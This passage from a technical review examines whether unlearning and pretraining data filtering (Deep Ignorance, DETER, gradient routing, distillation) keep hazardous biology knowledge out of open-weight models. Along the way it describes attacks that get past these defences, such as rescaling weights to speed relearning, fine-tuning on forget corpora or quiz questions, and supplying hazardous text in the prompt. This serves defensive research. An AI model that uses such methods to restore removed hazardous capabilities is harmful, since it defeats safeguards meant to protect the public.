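The attack takes more memory and time when the developer edits every layer. On SmolLM2, a model with 360 million weights, the attacker had to make the defended model about four times as large for α = 100,000 and ten times as large for α = 10,000,000. In the largest case, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes, and each update took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. This might stop a hobbyist working with a very large model, but it would be only a small obstacle for a well-funded group.

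Rosati and colleagues conclude that controlling learning speed cannot provide security against informed attackers. Their proof covers methods that raise the curvature through the weight matrices, and under standard assumptions about the data and the other parts of the network, no other component can raise it without limit. An alternative is to trap the attacker in a poor solution, but they argue that such traps are rare in deep networks, may not always exist and are computationally intractable to find. Noise in training can also let an attacker escape from them. They also doubt that moving the weights far from any harmful ones would work, because pretrained weights already lie close to good solutions for new tasks, and earlier attempts to increase the distance failed. Their arguments against these two alternatives are strong, but they are not proofs.

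### What removal can still achieve

The counterexamples do not weaken the guarantee that training cannot reveal a fact that is absent from the weights and the attacker's other material, even in combination. In the model with W = 0, an attacker who knows 4,000 of the 4,096 answers can install those in one update but still learns nothing about the other 96. Removal therefore protects best against attackers who lack a fact they need, and least when a few examples are enough to restore a general skill.

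Removal may also slow an attack in practice. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compares unlearned models with models retrained without the forget set, after giving both five of the removed examples. Models unlearned with SSD or POUR-D reached 90% accuracy on the forgotten material in fewer passes through the data than the retrained models, which had never seen that material. This is what one would expect if missing information makes relearning harder.

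Such delays are usually shorter than they first appear. *TamperBench* (2026) cites an observation that developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful updates, but that even the best defences last only several hundred updates when other researchers attack them.

A proof of slow recovery would have to limit how much progress an attacker can make with each update. For example, suppose every set of weights with the harmful ability is at least a distance D from the released weights, and no update moves the weights by more than r. Recovery then takes at least D/r updates. But an attacker who has the weights can choose a larger r and can reduce D by rescaling them. In the two-weight model, replacing (0, 1) with (0, 10) shortens the distance to the nearest perfect predictor from about 0.8 to 0.1.

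## Models trained without the hazardous text

A developer can leave hazardous documents out of pretraining instead of trying to remove their influence afterwards. The weights then contain no information about those documents beyond what the remaining text reveals. Certified unlearning tries to imitate this result, so a model trained on filtered data is a natural standard for judging an unlearned model. If unlearning has removed the knowledge, the two models should behave alike.

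### The Deep Ignorance models

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch for *Deep Ignorance*. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens, of which the first 500 billion were web text and the last 50 billion included more science and instructions. The models differed only in how the researchers filtered the data.

The filter has two stages. The first uses a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from 15,231 papers in WMDP's biology forget corpus. Any document with at least two of these terms goes to a small classifier, which keeps or discards it. The strong filter skips the classifier and discards everything the blocklist flags, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in the final phase. The weak filter uses the classifier in the final phase only, and removed 4.96% of the documents there. Filtering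 added less than 1% to the compute used, even with the classifier running throughout.

In a test, the blocklist missed about 2% of the relevant documents. It also flagged a lot of harmless text. In the more varied of two test sets, only 44% of the flagged documents were relevant, probably because the list includes broad terms such as "bioinformatics" and "coronaviruses".

| Model | All WMDP biology questions | Without the guessable questions | With no options shown | Average of four general benchmarks |
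|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 52.8% | 43.2% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 34.7% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 33.9% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The third column of scores is based on the probabilities the model gave to the four answers when the prompt did not list them. The strongly filtered model did no better than chance on this test. When the prompt listed the answers as multiple-choice options, it scored about ten points above chance, even after the researchers removed the 405 questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It may have worked out some answers from ordinary biology, or learned them from documents that the filter missed.

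Unfamiliarity with the test format does not explain the lower scores. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on almost 99,000 other multiple-choice documents, both improved by about two points and the gap remained.

These scores suggest that 25% is the wrong target for unlearning. A model of this size that never trained on the flagged documents gets about 40% of the full question set right, so an unlearned model that scores 25% has probably learned to answer badly. A comparison with circuit breaking, which pushes a model's activations on harmful text away from their usual directions, supports this. After circuit breaking, the unfiltered model scored lower on the multiple-choice questions than the filtered models did. But further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the circuit breaking, while the same training did not change the filtered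 models' scores.

### Ten thousand updates

The main attack trained each model on the 24,453 papers of the biology forget corpus in two passes. This came to 305 million tokens and about 10,000 updates, and took 17 hours on two high-end chips. O'Brien and colleagues ran the attack four times per model, changing all the weights in two runs and training only small added matrices in the other two. The filtered models still resisted at the end, whereas several hundred updates had undone earlier defences.

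O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 updates a large number, since anyone who can run a hundred can run thousands more at little cost. They expect good training data to be harder to get than more updates. The WMDP questions and datasets cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might be harder to collect. They leave open how much data an attacker would need.

### Hazardous text in the prompt

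Filtering does not stop a model from using hazardous text that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert to answer without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. This is consistent with the information bound, which does not cover information the attacker already has.

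Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering even when the prompt included the abstract. That protection failed when the attacker also fine-tuned the model, and no defence in the study withstood both attacks together.

How much this matters depends on the text. The researchers point out that a person who already has a paper containing the answer gains little from a model that repeats it. A model that can combine twenty papers into a working plan would be far more useful, but the test did not measure whether models can do this. A company that keeps its weights private could benefit from the same weakness by giving trusted users a database of sensitive papers and withholding it from everyone else.

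Filtering also seems to work only for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained without toxic and harmful text. These models were only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and they were easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt. The researchers suspect that models learn a precise scientific fact from a few documents but need no particular document to learn a tendency such as rudeness or compliance.

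### The rescaling challenge

In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues argued that the Deep Ignorance models' resistance came from how their weights happened to be scaled. They rescaled the strongly filtered model's queries and keys by a factor of 8, without changing its outputs, and slowed the unfiltered model with a factor of 1/24. They then trained each model on WMDP biology questions for 293 updates, with three random seeds.

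| Model | Query scale | Updates to reach 60% on training questions (median) | Final accuracy on training questions | Final accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 1 | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The last row is further evidence that slow recovery does not show that a model lacks the knowledge. The slowed unfiltered model recovered later than the filtered one, even though it had trained on all the hazardous text.

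The experiment lacks the comparison needed to support the stronger claim that filtering itself gives little or no resistance. Rosati and colleagues gave the filtered model a favourable scale but left the unfiltered model at its original one. By their theory, an attacker would choose the fastest version of each model. If a factor of 8 also speeds up the unfiltered model, the gap could reappear.

The near-tie of 69.3% and 68.9% also comes from questions whose answers the attacker had supplied. The held-out questions better measure what the model can add, and there the filtered model was still six points behind. With only 100 held-out questions, each score has a sampling error of about five points, and the three seeds changed only the order of the training questions, so the real gap could be close to zero or well above ten points.

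Rosati and colleagues call the original results "simply artifacts of the parameterization" in their introduction, but they later limit the conclusion to "these runs and budget", and the evidence supports only this narrower claim.

O'Brien and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply. Casper, O'Brien and many others suggest in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that changes to pretraining data could make models safer, but that paper appeared in August, two months before the challenge.

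### Papers or quiz questions

The studies also gave the attacker very different material:

| Study | Training material | Longest attack | Result for the strongly filtered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 24,453 scientific papers | About 10,000 updates | Still resistant |
| Rosati and colleagues, February 2026 | 1,020 WMDP biology questions | 510 updates | Passed 60% after about 126 updates |
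| Rosati and colleagues, October 2026 | 1,173 WMDP biology questions | 293 updates | 45.3%, or 54.0% after rescaling |

The February result depended on the learning rate. Rosati and colleagues found that at a third of the successful rate, the filtered model had reached only 47.6% when the budget ran out. O'Brien and colleagues used a rate between those two and trained for about twenty times as many updates, so the learning rate alone is unlikely to explain why their attack failed, and the training material probably matters more.

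Quiz questions teach a model how to take the quiz. A simple calculation shows how far that could go. Suppose the filtered model learned to answer all 405 guessable questions correctly and learned no biology, so that it still got 34.7% of the other 868 right. Its total score would be

(405 + 0.347 × 868) / 1,273 ≈ 55%

The same assumption gives the unfiltered model 61%. The measured scores after the October attack were 54.0% and 60.0%. Both models may therefore have learned little except how to spot the right option, in which case the six-point gap is roughly the original effect of filtering. They could still have learned some biology, and a few of the guessable questions may be hard for models this small. Repeating the attack and scoring only the 868 other questions would help determine whether the models learned any biology.

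O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers with false content and added the results to the training data, hoping to make the models harder to attack. Training on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores instead. False papers should not teach correct answers, so the researchers suspect the models became better at exploiting patterns in the questions.

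None of these experiments repeats the original attack on a rescaled model. Until someone does, the 10,000-update result holds for an attacker who trains the weights as released on papers, but it may not hold for one who rescales the weights or already has a large set of questions and answers.

### Slower than never having learned

Filtering does not give the longest possible recovery time. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) targeted medical knowledge in models with up to about 1 billion weights. It removed the documents with the most medical content, up to 20% of all tokens, and trained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary updates, it added one that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents.

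They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did:

| Method, at 1 billion weights | PubMed tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

The advantage of suppression over filtering grew with model size, from 3 times as many tokens at 113 million weights to 20 times at 1 billion. General performance hardly changed, but the models became somewhat worse at ordinary biology questions.

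The suppressed model was trained on the removed documents, so its weights depend on them, while the filtered model's weights do not. The suppressed model therefore had more information about the documents, yet it was slower to retrain. Glarou and Jaggi chose the best learning rate for each attack but did not report any attack with rescaled weights. Rescaling might remove part of the delay.

The filtered model needed only 0.10 million tokens here, compared with more than 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two figures measure different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, long before it learns the facts tested in a quiz.

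Token filtering, the third method in the table, blanks out the medical words in a document and keeps the rest. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites evidence that unwanted words often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so discarding whole documents wastes good data.

Filtering may also suit specialised biological models, which learn from protein sequences instead of prose. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 35 million to 3 billion weights. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but not other proteins, and the effect was stronger in larger models. Viral proteins in a database are also easier to label than dangerous ideas in web text.

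### Confining the knowledge to removable weights

How well a filter works depends on how accurately the documents are labelled. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps the hazardous documents in the training data but controls which weights learn from them. The developer sets aside some weights for hazardous knowledge, lets documents labelled hazardous update only those weights, and deletes the reserved weights after training.

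Deleting the reserved weights is exactly equivalent to filtering if they are switched off whenever the model trains on ordinary text, because the other weights then receive the same updates as in filtered training. If the reserved weights are left on, they affect the model's errors on ordinary text and therefore what the other weights learn, so some information about the hazardous documents can survive the deletion.

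Gradient routing may have an advantage over filtering when the developer fails to label some hazardous documents. In filtered training, the model learns from such a document with all its weights. With gradient routing, the reserved weights may already predict the document's content, which leaves little for the other weights to learn. For cross-entropy loss, the gradient on the correct token's logit has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model already assigns to that token. If the reserved weights have raised p from 25% to 99%, the magnitude falls from 0.75 to 0.01. This works only if the reserved weights are active when the model trains on the unlabelled document.

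In 2025, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues tested a later version called selective gradient masking by removing biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia. When some labels were wrong, it balanced forgetting and general performance better than filtering did. An attacker needed seven times as many updates to restore the knowledge as with RMU. However, RMU is a weak baseline, and Wikipedia is much smaller than the data used to train a commercial model.

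### Distilling an unlearned model

Another approach starts from a finished model. The developer applies an ordinary unlearning method, then trains a new model from random weights to imitate the unlearned one's outputs. This is distillation, with the old model as teacher and the new one as student. The student never receives the teacher's weights, so

I(S;θ_student) ≤ I(S; training texts and teacher's outputs)

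Knowledge that the teacher retains but that never appears in its outputs cannot reach the student. Suppressing an output is fairly easy, and distilling the suppressed model can then produce a student whose weights do not contain the knowledge.

However, the teacher's outputs must be free of the knowledge. The student usually learns from the teacher's full list of probabilities, so if the teacher still gives the correct answer a slightly higher probability than the wrong ones, the student can learn to favor it too. The training texts must not contain the answer either.

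Lee, Foote and colleagues tested distillation in 2025. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes their distilled models as matching the performance of a model trained only on harmless data. To save compute, Lee, Foote and colleagues also tried starting the student from a copy of the teacher with noise added to its weights. On artificial language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest setting was as robust as retraining with perfect filtering, used 60% to 80% of the compute, and required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues note that the models had at most 500 million weights and the attacks lasted at most 500 updates. Nobody has shown that the result holds for a large model and a determined attacker.

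### Which developers filter

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that most leading developers do some basic filtering for safety. O'Brien and colleagues cite 2025 documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google that mention removing harmful content from pretraining data. None gives precise details of what the developer removed, how much, or how well the filtering worked.

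Some developers name hazardous knowledge as a target of their data filtering. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, the open-weight models released in August 2025, describes filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content that OpenAI had already used for GPT-4o. In the same month, Anthropic described an experiment in which filtering such content from the training data reduced a model's above-chance accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by about a third, without a noticeable loss on other tests.

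*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content, personal data and duplicates from the training data, and leaves filters for specific harms to future work. Grok 4.6's high score on the WMDP biology questions suggests that any filtering xAI did left most of the knowledge they test in place.
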